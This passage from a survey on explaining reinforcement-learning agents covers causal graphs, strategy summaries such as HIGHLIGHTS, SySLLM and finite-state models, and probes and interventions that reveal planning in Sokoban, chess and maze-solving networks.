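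In one study, 90 participants each saw three tasks, one with no explanations, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations. In the first two tasks, fighting an enemy and rescuing a missing unit, participants predicted the agent's next action. In the third, they worked with the agent to build a series of structures and chose their own next action.

Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in all three tasks, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the shared building task, where people chose correctly 81% of the time with distal explanations and 50% with causal ones. In the other two tasks, the differences (60% versus 50%, and 80% versus 71%) could be due to chance. The gain in the building task may have been large because people had to decide how to help the agent, and knowing its next action helps with that even if they can't predict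 its behaviour in general.

### Learning the causal graph

Drawing the graph by hand takes expertise and becomes impractical in large environments. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) learn the graph from recorded play instead. They draw an arrow from one variable to another if the first variable's current value helps predict the second's next value even when the action and all other current values are known. They test the action the same way. A neural network then learns how strongly each cause matters under each action, and the explanation leaves out the weak causes.

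To explain an action, the method uses this causal world model and the agent's policy to simulate the most likely next few steps. It then highlights every path from the action to a reward.

One example is a StarCraft II task in which the agent has 15 minutes to train as many marines as possible and gets 1 point for each. The method's graph showed that a supply depot allows the agent to build barracks and raises the limit on marines, and that barracks produce marines, although nobody had given the method these rules. In a separate test environment with misleading correlations, the method recovered 99.3% of the true dependencies, while a version that skipped the search for the graph's arrows and relied on the neural network alone recovered 90.0%. In the marine task, that version produced false explanations, such as that the number of supply depots grows naturally with time.

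The graph depends on what the agent tried. In the marine task, the graph had no arrow from workers to money, although more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent hadn't built extra workers often enough to reveal the connection.

The graph is wrong about StarCraft II, but this gap may correctly reflect what the agent could learn, because the agent learned its policy from experience that the causal model simulated. Extra workers probably earned nothing in that simulation. In Yu and colleagues' three other tasks, agents trained with this sparse model also performed about as well as those trained with ordinary, denser models.

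People have to choose the method's variables. The game provides hundreds, and the researchers reduced them to six, including the numbers of workers and barracks. Anything left off such a list can't appear in an explanation.

### Games with many units and teams of agents

Putting actions on the arrows works less well when a player controls many units at once. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, point out that each type of unit in such games usually has fixed abilities. Attacking units have only the ability to attack, so an arrow always runs from them to the enemy base while they are destroying it, and it adds little to what a viewer can already see.

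One approach leaves out the agent's actions and looks for effects between quantities such as the number of barracks and the number of enemy units. For each pair, a statistical model estimates how a change in one quantity would affect the other if everything else stayed the same. The method draws an arrow between them only if at least 97.5% of the estimates point in the same direction. In a small strategy game, the method took 0.5 seconds, compared with 7 to 21 seconds for two standard methods based on independence tests.

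These graphs combine the rules of the game with the agent's habits. Barracks lead to more long-range units only if the agent uses them to make such units, so an agent that preferred heavy units would have a different graph in the same game. The graphs are easier to misread than a diagram of the rules, because readers can't tell from an arrow whether it reflects a rule or a habit.

Zhang and colleagues tested the graphs with eight experienced players of strategy games. With a graph of the current situation, the players correctly answered 8 of 8 questions about what would happen next. Without it, they correctly answered 4 of 8, although they could look back at earlier states and see which features mattered most. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for a proper statistical comparison.

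When several agents act as a team, the answer to a "why not" question may involve another agent. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) studies teams in which each agent has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. The method records which agents complete which tasks and in what order. If a user asks why robots 2 and 4 don't do task C when only task A is complete, the method looks for the smallest set of conditions that separates this situation from those where they did task C. The answer might be that a robot may need to complete task B first. The answer includes "may" because the records don't show whether B came before C.

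In a study with 21 people, these explanations led to significantly more correct answers than a method that explained each robot separately and merged the results. But in a simulated warehouse with 4 robots and 19 tasks, the robots' work was so loosely coordinated that all 153 conditions in the explanations were uncertain. Even a definite condition shows only what happened in the recorded runs. If the robots always do A before C, A may be necessary for C, or they may have learned to work in that order.

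### A correct chain may not be the agent's reason

The main objection to causal explanations is that they may describe the game correctly without explaining why the agent acted. The causal graph of the key-and-door grid is the same for the agent that seeks the exit and the agent that collects keys, because it describes the grid. If someone asks why the key collector moved left, the explanation based on the graph is "to get the key, to open the door, to reach the exit". Getting the key does let the agent open the door and reach the exit, but it moved left because it collects keys.

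*Distal Explanations* criticizes the earlier method because its equations model the environment, so they can show that an action makes sense in the game but not what led the agent to choose it. The decision tree only partly solves this problem. It captures the conditions under which the agent acts, but the goal still comes from the hand-drawn graph, which ends in the training reward. A tree trained on the grid with one key would be the same for both agents, since they make the same moves.

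Yu and colleagues argue that using one model for both training and explanation makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. The shared model does connect the explanations to what the agent learned from, but two agents can learn different goals from the same experience, as in the earlier example of "get the coin" and "go right". *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that also learns a causal model alongside the policy, and reports that its explanations vary 82% less between similar states than random ones do. Stable explanations can still be wrong about the agent, and random ones are an easy baseline to beat. Zhang and colleagues claim only to model the policy's behaviour, and say their graphs don't recover the agent's internal reasoning.

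Even if explanations help people predict an agent's actions, they may not reveal the agent's actual goal. The StarCraft II agent was trained to win, so participants who learned from the explanations how supply depots lead to victory could predict many of its moves without knowing anything specific about the agent. A stricter study would include an agent known to have an odd goal, such as building depots for their own sake, and check whether the explanations help people notice that goal.

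One can also test a causal explanation by changing the environment so that the action no longer helps. If the agent builds depots in order to train marines, it should build fewer when marines no longer need them. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes picked up the key even when there was no door. In those runs, "to open the door" can't correctly explain what the key was for, although the model may have wrongly believed that it would need the key. Distinguishing that mistaken belief from a preference for keys requires evidence about the agent itself, such as a plan inside its network that includes a door.

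## Summarising a strategy over whole episodes

Explaining each action separately is impractical when an agent takes thousands. Someone who wants to know how an agent generally plays, perhaps to choose between two agents or to prepare to supervise one, needs a shorter account. Researchers have reduced hours of play to a few video clips, a paragraph of text or a diagram with a handful of states, and each format leaves out different information.

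### Choosing clips by what is at stake

A random stretch of play may show very little, such as a self-driving car sitting in traffic. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, instead choose moments by state importance, the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-value in a state:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A large gap means that, by the agent's own estimate, the wrong action would cost it a lot of reward. Saulières traces the measure to work by Clouse in 1996. These are the values along the fastest route through the key-and-door grid:

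| Position in the middle row | Best Q-value | Worst Q-value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 3, no key | 5.90 | 4.78 | 1.12 |
| Column 2, no key | 6.56 | 5.31 | 1.25 |
| Column 1, with key | 7.29 | 5.90 | 1.39 |
| Column 2, with key | 8.10 | 6.56 | 1.54 |
| Column 3, with key | 9.00 | 7.29 | 1.71 |
| Column 4 (doorway) | 10.00 | 8.10 | 1.90 |

The worst move always wastes two steps, and this delay reduces the expected reward more when that reward is higher. Importance is therefore highest in the doorway, where the right move is obvious, and lowest at the first step away from the door, which most needs explaining.

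The ranking would change if the square above column 3 were a pit that deducted 10 points and ended the episode. The agent's two visits to column 3 would then have importances of 15.90 and 19.

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent for 50 episodes and keeps the five most important states so far, replacing the least important when it finds a more important one. Each state becomes a clip of 40 consecutive states that ends 10 states after the important one, so viewers also see how the agent got there and what it did next. A minimum gap between clips prevents overlap. In the grid, a clip of the doorway would include the whole trip to the key, but in a longer task, the step that made success possible may come well before the clip starts.

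The five most important states may also look similar. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important. This gives different but less important situations a better chance of staying in the summary.

### What people learned from the clips

Amir and Amir tested the clips with three agents that had trained on the game Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched clips of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a bonus for picking the better agent.

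In the first study, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, possibly because the strongest took more risks early on. In a second study, with 48 people, participants did better with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents.

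People's confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. In the second study, they chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think they have seen enough because they don't know what it left out.

The clips leave out ordinary play and don't show how often the selected situations occur. Several participants justified their choice by citing a single event, such as Pac-Man getting caught. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may look similar in their highlights because they act alike in critical states, even if one is much better overall. If the highlights show different situations, viewers can't tell how either agent would have acted in the situations shown for the other.

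The selection also relies on the agent's own Q-values. If the agent is badly trained, these values may not identify a critical moment, so the summary may never show the agent's worst blind spots. And when many actions are available, the gap in Q-values may depend on a terrible action that the agent would never take.

### Ranking whole trajectories

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, score whole trajectories. They multiply the importance of each state by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, then take the average:

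I(trajectory) = average of I(s) × |V(s) / V(goal)|

V(s) is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come, which usually rises as the agent approaches the goal. In the grid, we can use the doorway's value of 10 for V(goal). The fastest trajectory then scores 1.20. A trajectory in which the agent first bumps into the locked door three times scores 1.02, because the agent spends more of its time far from the exit.

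The test used runs from throughout training, both good and bad. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the five runs ranked highest on state importance alone averaged 117 points, and all reached the 1,000-step limit. When the ranking also included closeness to the goal, the top five averaged 207 points and 319 steps. Importance alone may have favoured long runs because a hovering craft keeps facing choices that could end in a crash. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height, the improvement was tiny, from 70.0 to 68.8 steps.

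To explain why the agent took one route rather than another, Clifford and colleagues pick the run with the best result from the top-ranked ones. At each state along it, they make the agent choose a different action and then let it follow its policy. Every alternative run took longer in Acrobot and earned less reward in LunarLander. When they chose the original run by importance alone, some alternatives did better than the original.

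Some of this advantage is built in, because the method selects a run with an excellent result before making the comparison. The comparison shows that the route was good, but not that it was typical of the agent. The method is also less useful once training is complete. Clifford and colleagues found that a fully trained agent's runs are nearly identical in quality, and suggest looking for the few critical states within one run instead.

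### Describing the pattern in words

People who are shown clips or rankings have to work out the agent's strategy themselves. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) describes SySLLM, a system that uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to do this for them. Simple rules first turn each observation and action into a text caption, for example that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left and moves forward. The model then receives the captions, the rewards, a description of the task and instructions to summarise the agent's policy. If the record is too long, the model summarises it in parts and then summarises those summaries.

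The model writes several candidate summaries because its answers vary. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. SySLLM ranks the candidates by distance from the average and picks one from the middle of the ranking, so that the chosen summary should be neither too generic nor too unusual.

Admoni and colleagues tried this on agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, and Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In one grid, an agent that could see only nearby squares had to find a key and unlock a door. The summary described it as following the right-hand wall and reacting only to objects close by, a pattern that is hard to pick out from a few clips.

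To check SySLLM's summaries, the researchers had six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watch two minutes of each agent's play and write their own summaries. The researchers then split all the summaries into separate claims and gave 1 point for a full match and 0.5 for a partial one. Recall, the share of the experts' claims that also appeared in SySLLM's summary, averaged 0.840. Precision, the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts supported, averaged 0.839. Recall was lowest, at 0.687, for the agent that was best at unlocking the door.

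In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the text summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. But when participants matched a summary to one of three videos of agents, the text gave no significant advantage over the clips. For the agent with limited vision, people who had read the text were more confident but not significantly more accurate.

### When a fluent summary adds a strategy

A language model can write a coherent account of behaviour that has no coherent logic behind it. SySLLM's instructions also describe the purpose of the task, so the model can supply a purpose that the agent's moves don't reveal. In the key-and-door grid, it might use that description to write that a key collector "fetches the key to open the door".

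Readers may mistake a description of an agent's behaviour for its actual reasoning. An earlier version of *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2025) quotes a participant who believed the text had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", although the text came only from captions of the agent's behaviour.

Language models also make mistakes when the evidence is sufficient. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models records of rock-paper-scissors games and asked them to identify each player's strategy from a list. Some players chose at random with fixed probabilities, while others followed a rule based on earlier rounds. All seven model set-ups did worse on average with the players who followed rules, although for GPT-5 the difference could be due to chance. Extending the record from 100 to 1,000 rounds didn't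 help and often made the results worse. A simple statistical method, which picked the strategy that made the record most likely, was right every time.

Checking how often an agent does something can't confirm a claim about when or why it does it, because a wrong claim can still match the frequencies. For example, a player who always copies the opponent's last move may play rock, paper and scissors equally often, just like one who chooses at random. When the models also had to continue the games, they misidentified 282 strategies, but in 42% of these cases the proportions of the three moves were almost exactly right (within 0.02, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different).

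Admoni and colleagues used several checks against invented strategies. Choosing among candidates can filter out an unusual error, but not one that most candidates share. The experts all rejected one clear invention, the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls". But they too had only watched the agent, so they could judge what it did better than what it was trying to do.

The most direct check was to summarise an agent that moved at random. SySLLM described the agent's behaviour as unstructured, with keys picked up and dropped but not used effectively. This is reassuring, but the case was easy because the random agent never unlocked the door. A skilled agent with an unexpected goal would be a harder test.

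The researchers also compared the summaries with performance figures. For example, they cite a 93% success rate to support the claim that an agent turns towards the nearest key or door. But many other strategies could succeed as often. It would be more convincing to count how often the agent turned towards the nearest key or door when others were also in view.

### Turning the record into a finite-state model

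A finite-state model has a limited number of states and a set of possible transitions between them. It is harder to read than a paragraph, but it makes definite predictions that researchers can check against new runs.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) builds such models for a language-model agent that tests the security of deliberately vulnerable computers. The agent ran 20 times on each of 12 computers. Its commands and their results varied too much to compare directly, so a language model proposed broader categories, merged those that meant the same thing, and labelled every step with a type of action and a type of result.

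An algorithm called Alergia then arranges the labelled runs in a tree that branches wherever the runs diverge. It merges points in the tree if the runs continue from them in similar ways, and converts the number of runs that follow each branch into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

On the fastest route through the key-and-door grid, the agent visits column 3 twice, going left the first time and right the second. A model with a single state for column 3 would give each direction a probability of 50%, making the agent's choice look random. With enough runs, Alergia's merging rule should keep the two visits as separate states because they lead to different futures, even if the labels don't include the key.

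In one of the security tasks, the chain showed that the agent usually began by gathering information. After it found a usable weakness, it succeeded immediately in 30% of cases and otherwise explored further first. One common early step often led to a badly formed command. A single successful run would not show how typical any of this was. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say they don't know exactly why the agent made a check when it already had the information it needed.

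The chains can still be too large to read. For one task, keeping only the shortest paths to success reduced the chain from 57 states to 7 and made the crucial discovery easy to see. This also removes failures, so the result shows how the agent succeeds rather than how it usually behaves. For another task, keeping the most likely transitions and merging states that formed loops cut 41 states to 7, but made an important step hard to pick out from routine exploration. The researchers have not yet tested whether the diagrams help people.

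The chains contain some usable knowledge about how to do the tasks. A smaller language model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts on its own and 38.3% when it received suggestions from the chain one step at a time. However, this doesn't show why the original agent acted as it did.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule, with one state for each type of activity. For 12 datasets of agent records, this gave models with 7 to 43 states. The researchers checked the models by replaying runs they had held back, and on the eight main datasets the models allowed at least 99.7% of the steps on average. A model that allowed every sequence would also pass this test, so they tried random and shuffled sequences on some of the datasets. The models rejected all the random sequences and at least 99.9% of the shuffled ones.

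Yet a model can pass these checks without revealing much about a particular agent. In simulated customer service, a single finite-state model perfectly fitted the runs of four language models. Cho and colleagues conclude that the possible sequences depend more on the tools, tasks and instructions than on the language model. The four language models may still differ in how often they take each path.

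Diagrams of teams can also mislead by showing combinations of tasks that never happen. Suppose two robots each do task A more often than any other task, but never both do it in the same run. A diagram that highlights each robot's most likely sequence of tasks separately would show both doing A. Boggess and colleagues compared their own team summaries with diagrams of this kind in a study with 20 people. Participants rated the summaries as slightly more complete, but not significantly better in other respects.

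### Rare behaviour and unrealised intentions

Summaries favour behaviour that is frequent or that the agent's estimates mark as critical. If an agent does something in 1 episode out of 100, there is an 82% chance that it won't appear in 20 runs, the number used to build each ATLAS chain, and a 61% chance that it won't appear in 50 episodes, the number SySLLM used for each MiniGrid agent. Even if the behaviour appears in those episodes, the summary may omit it. Cho and colleagues delete most transitions that occur only once, which makes their models tidier but could remove the only dangerous action in the record.

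Recording more episodes makes rare behaviour easier to find, but it doesn't reveal what an agent would do in a situation that never comes up. The taxi from the earlier forecasting example would head for the petrol station if traffic delayed it early in the trip. If every recorded trip has clear roads, this behaviour won't appear in the clips, the text or the finite-state model.

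## Reading plans inside game-playing networks

If a network represents its future moves before it makes them, researchers may be able to read the plan from its activations, the numbers it computes from its input to choose a move. This may work even if the agent never carries out the plan. Researchers have tried it mainly with networks that play chess and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

### What would count as planning

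An agent can look as if it plans when it doesn't. In the key-and-door grid, an agent using only a table of Q-values can fetch the key and reach the exit, although nothing in the table represents the door as a later step. A large network could also appear to plan by using many rules of thumb.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. It sets three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence how it acts. An agent can meet these conditions without a separate model of its environment, so they also apply to model-free agents.

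To meet these criteria in the grid, a network would have to represent the trip to the key and back through the door before its first move. It would have to drop that plan if it predicted that the key wouldn't open the door. Altering the plan inside the network would also have to change how the agent moves.

### Probes and interventions

To look for a plan, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that reads a given piece of information from a network's activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score:

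score(k) = w_k · g

Here g is a list of activations and w_k is a list of weights, one per activation, that the probe learns from examples. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. Researchers keep probes this simple so that the probe can't compute much of the answer itself.

An accurate probe is weak evidence on its own. A well-trained agent in the key-and-door grid always makes the same six moves, so a probe could predict the third move perfectly without using the activations. Researchers guard against this by varying the task and comparing the probe with one given only the raw input, or one trained on a network with random weights.

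These comparisons can't show whether the network uses the information. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), probes mainly support the claim that information is present, while interventions support the claim that behaviour depends on it. In an intervention, researchers change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. They can set some activations to zero, replace them with activations from a run on a different input, or shift them in a chosen direction by adding numbers to them.

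### A Sokoban agent that plans

In the version of Sokoban that Bush and colleagues used, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid with walls. It can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agent is a recurrent network, which carries its activations over from one move to the next. It has three layers, and each stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times. During each run, called a tick, information can spread between neighbouring squares. The agent trained for 250 million moves without a model of the game. Earlier work found that agents of this type solve more puzzles when made to stand still for a few moves first, which suggested that they use the time to plan.

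Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two pieces of information about each square:

- The agent's approach direction is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- The box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. In the key-and-door grid, the approach direction for the doorway would be "left" from the start, even while the agent walks away from the door.

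The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept and layer. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square, so it had just 160 weights. Because the correct value for most squares is "never", a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting "never". The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which measures how well the probe identifies each of the five values and gives them equal weight.

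The probes scored far higher than baseline probes given the raw board. Adding the surrounding squares to the input hardly improved the probes, although it improved the baseline a lot. So the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

When the researchers decoded all the squares at once, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a gap. These routes changed as the agent played. In one level, the arrows first followed a short route that wasn't feasible, then switched to a longer one. In another, they first led a box to one target and later to a different one.

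Bush and colleagues take these revisions as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. Of the three conditions, this one has the weakest support, because the examples were selected and the arrows don't show what caused a revision. In a broader test, the agent had to stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over 1,000 episodes, the decoded plans matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well as the ticks passed. The closer match alone shows that the plan settles, not that it improves, but the extra time also helped the agent solve more levels.

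To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Normally the agent takes the short route. They changed the activations at selected squares by adding the probe's own weights for the answer they wanted:

g′ = g + w_k

They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested this on 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for a box's route, and repeated the tests with random weights of similar size.

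| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe's weights worked much better than random ones, especially for the agent's route. The weakest result was for boxes in layer 1, where random weights worked more than half as often as the probe's. In the examples the researchers show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, so the agent seems to have followed a changed plan rather than taken another path by chance.

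Bush and colleagues also tracked the agent's plans during training. They saved a copy of the agent every million moves for the first 50 million, and the copies whose plans were easier to decode tended to gain more from extra thinking time. The researchers also report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but it is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan.

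### How the network builds a plan

Probes can show what the plan is, but not how the network arrives at it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained much of that process by studying the weights of another network with the same basic design, trained on 10 × 10 boards.

The 32 numbers per square in each layer form 32 channels, each of which is a map of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and could read many of them without a probe. For example, a high value at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They called 59 channels "path channels" because these store the routes of the boxes or the agent. Another 16 either hold the next move or mark objects such as targets, and the remaining 21 had no clear meaning.

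The network builds routes with kernels, small grids of weights through which the values at one square affect its neighbours at the next tick. If a box will go right from one square, it will arrive at the next square to the right, so a forward kernel raises the "push right" value there. A backward kernel does the reverse, since a box that goes right from a square may have come from the square on its left. This simplified example shows a box that has to travel four squares to a target:

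| Step | Square 1 (box) | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | | | right | |
| 2 | right | right | right | right | |

The route grows from both ends and joins in the middle after two steps, whereas growing it from the box alone would take four. Bush and colleagues had suspected this two-way search from the way their decoded arrows spread. Other kernels let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

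The network uses the same kernels to abandon bad routes. Obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. If a route runs into a wall, the backward kernel carries the negative value back along the route, which cancels the last few steps and allows another route to emerge, a form of backtracking. When two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other, so the slightly stronger one soon wins. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this competition, both routes stayed active in a level with two equally good routes.

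This mechanism gives better evidence of evaluation than the selected examples did, but the evaluation is incomplete. The agent lost 0.1 points for every move in training, yet the values in the path channels don't reflect route length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it connects to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. So an agent can appear to minimize moves without representing the penalty for them in its plans.

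To test the role of the path channels, the researchers erased the information these channels had stored from earlier moves. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing the information from 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

They also changed individual channels to make the agent take a different next move. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 82.5% with a probe for box movement. For the agent's own movement, it worked 53.2% of the time with the channels and 20.7% with a probe. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well without isolating what causes it.

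The 20.7% is far below the success rates above 90% that Bush and colleagues reported for the agent's route, but the tests differed. Taufeeque and colleagues counted single moves, including those where the agent was pushing a box and the channels for its own route didn't matter, while Bush and colleagues used levels designed around a choice of route.

To further test their account, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-building kernels by 1.4, which should make longer routes more stable. The agent could then solve a 40 × 40 level. They also found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks they trained separately.

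### Look-ahead in a chess network

The first evidence of this kind from chess came from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program that tries out moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network.

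They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves but a smaller version doesn't. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move in a puzzle is the starting player's second turn, after the opponent's reply.

The network has 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers altered each board slightly so that a different move became best, and ran the network on both versions. They then used activation patching, copying the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. If this made the correct move less likely, the replaced activations held information that the network needed.

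The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares that were neither altered nor the landing square of the first or third move averaged only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head (a component that moves information between squares) that often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Blocking this single connection reduced the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

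These results show that the network looks ahead along one line of play, but not that it compares different lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the seventh move, which is the player's fourth. A probe for the seventh move was far less accurate than those for earlier moves, though still better than a probe on a random network.

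Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves that the network favored about equally. Disrupting the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, as one would expect if it compared the two. But Cruz says the results can't settle whether the network plans or relies on sophisticated pattern matching. The importance of a future move varied greatly with the pattern of landing squares, and the attention head identified by Jenner and colleagues mattered most in positions that led to checkmate.

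### When the network looks ahead correctly but plays another move

In August 2025, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek showed in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the same chess network's look-ahead may find the right move without determining what the network plays. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle or late layer, but the network finally chose a different one. They called these forgotten puzzles. After applying the earlier study's other selection criteria, they had 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. In almost half of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line ended in checkmate.

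The look-ahead still seemed to work in these positions. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Blocking the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found again reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also selected puzzles in which patching revealed look-ahead and the network still ranked the correct move first just before the last layer. In these puzzles, blocking the connection dropped the correct move from first place 29.9% of the time.

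The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. In 68.3%, the network chose a quiet move instead of a check or capture. Sandmann and colleagues found that the later layers increasingly favour safe play, such as protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. When they shifted the activations in a late layer to give the opponent's threats less weight, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

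They conclude that learned preferences for safety override the look-ahead. The experiment supports this, but part of the improvement may come simply from the shift making the network more aggressive, which suits puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same shift also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, where there was no correct choice to override. Overall, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

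The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes. Leela's network learns to imitate the search program's choices, and when the researchers ran that program on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. A separate output of the network estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. The CoinRun agent's moves and value estimates disagreed in a similar way.

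Finding a plan in a network therefore doesn't establish that the plan determined the move. Jenner and colleagues couldn't have seen this problem, because they kept only puzzles that the network solved. Someone who decoded the look-ahead in a forgotten puzzle might explain the quiet move as preparation for a sacrifice that the network had rejected. To explain a particular move, researchers need to disrupt the plan in that position and check whether the move changes.

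### Moving an internal goal

Some networks represent a target without any visible plan for reaching it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

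In mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the researchers could partly predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. Predictions based on three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes split were right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels had high values at the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' values with values from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the split in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, but not entirely.

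The researchers then set one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network to a high value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the agent's usual path to the top right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

These channels may not represent a goal. They may only record where the cheese is, while other parts of the network make the agent go there. Changing the channels would redirect the agent in either case. The experiment also didn't reveal any sequence of future moves, so its results don't meet the conditions for planning.

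A later project, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, studied an agent that collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. It found that the same channels were active for all the targets, at different levels, instead of each target having its own.

In a test maze without locks, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key in 94% of runs, and it still navigated the maze. According to the write-up, such a change may work through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses. A more natural test set the activations to zero, a value within their usual range, in three arms of a four-armed maze. The agent then always went to the fourth arm.

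These experiments show how to change the agent's current target, but not whether it collects keys for their own sake or because it expects locks. To find out, researchers would also have to check whether the agent represents a lock as the next step.

### Beyond chosen concepts and small boards

Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts the Sokoban agent uses. If the guess is wrong, a probe may find nothing even though the network has a plan. Du and Chung (2026) illustrate how much this choice matters in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, where they gave teams of AI agents the Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms plans. On average, the agents rediscovered 75.8% of the original study's 11 main findings, but they missed the two-way search.

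Other AI research systems rediscovered only 6 to 19% of the findings, apparently because, based on their records, they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on. The AI models may have seen the original study in training, but the less successful systems used the same models, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the better result. The teams also had an easier task than someone studying an unfamiliar network, because they knew from the start to look for plans.

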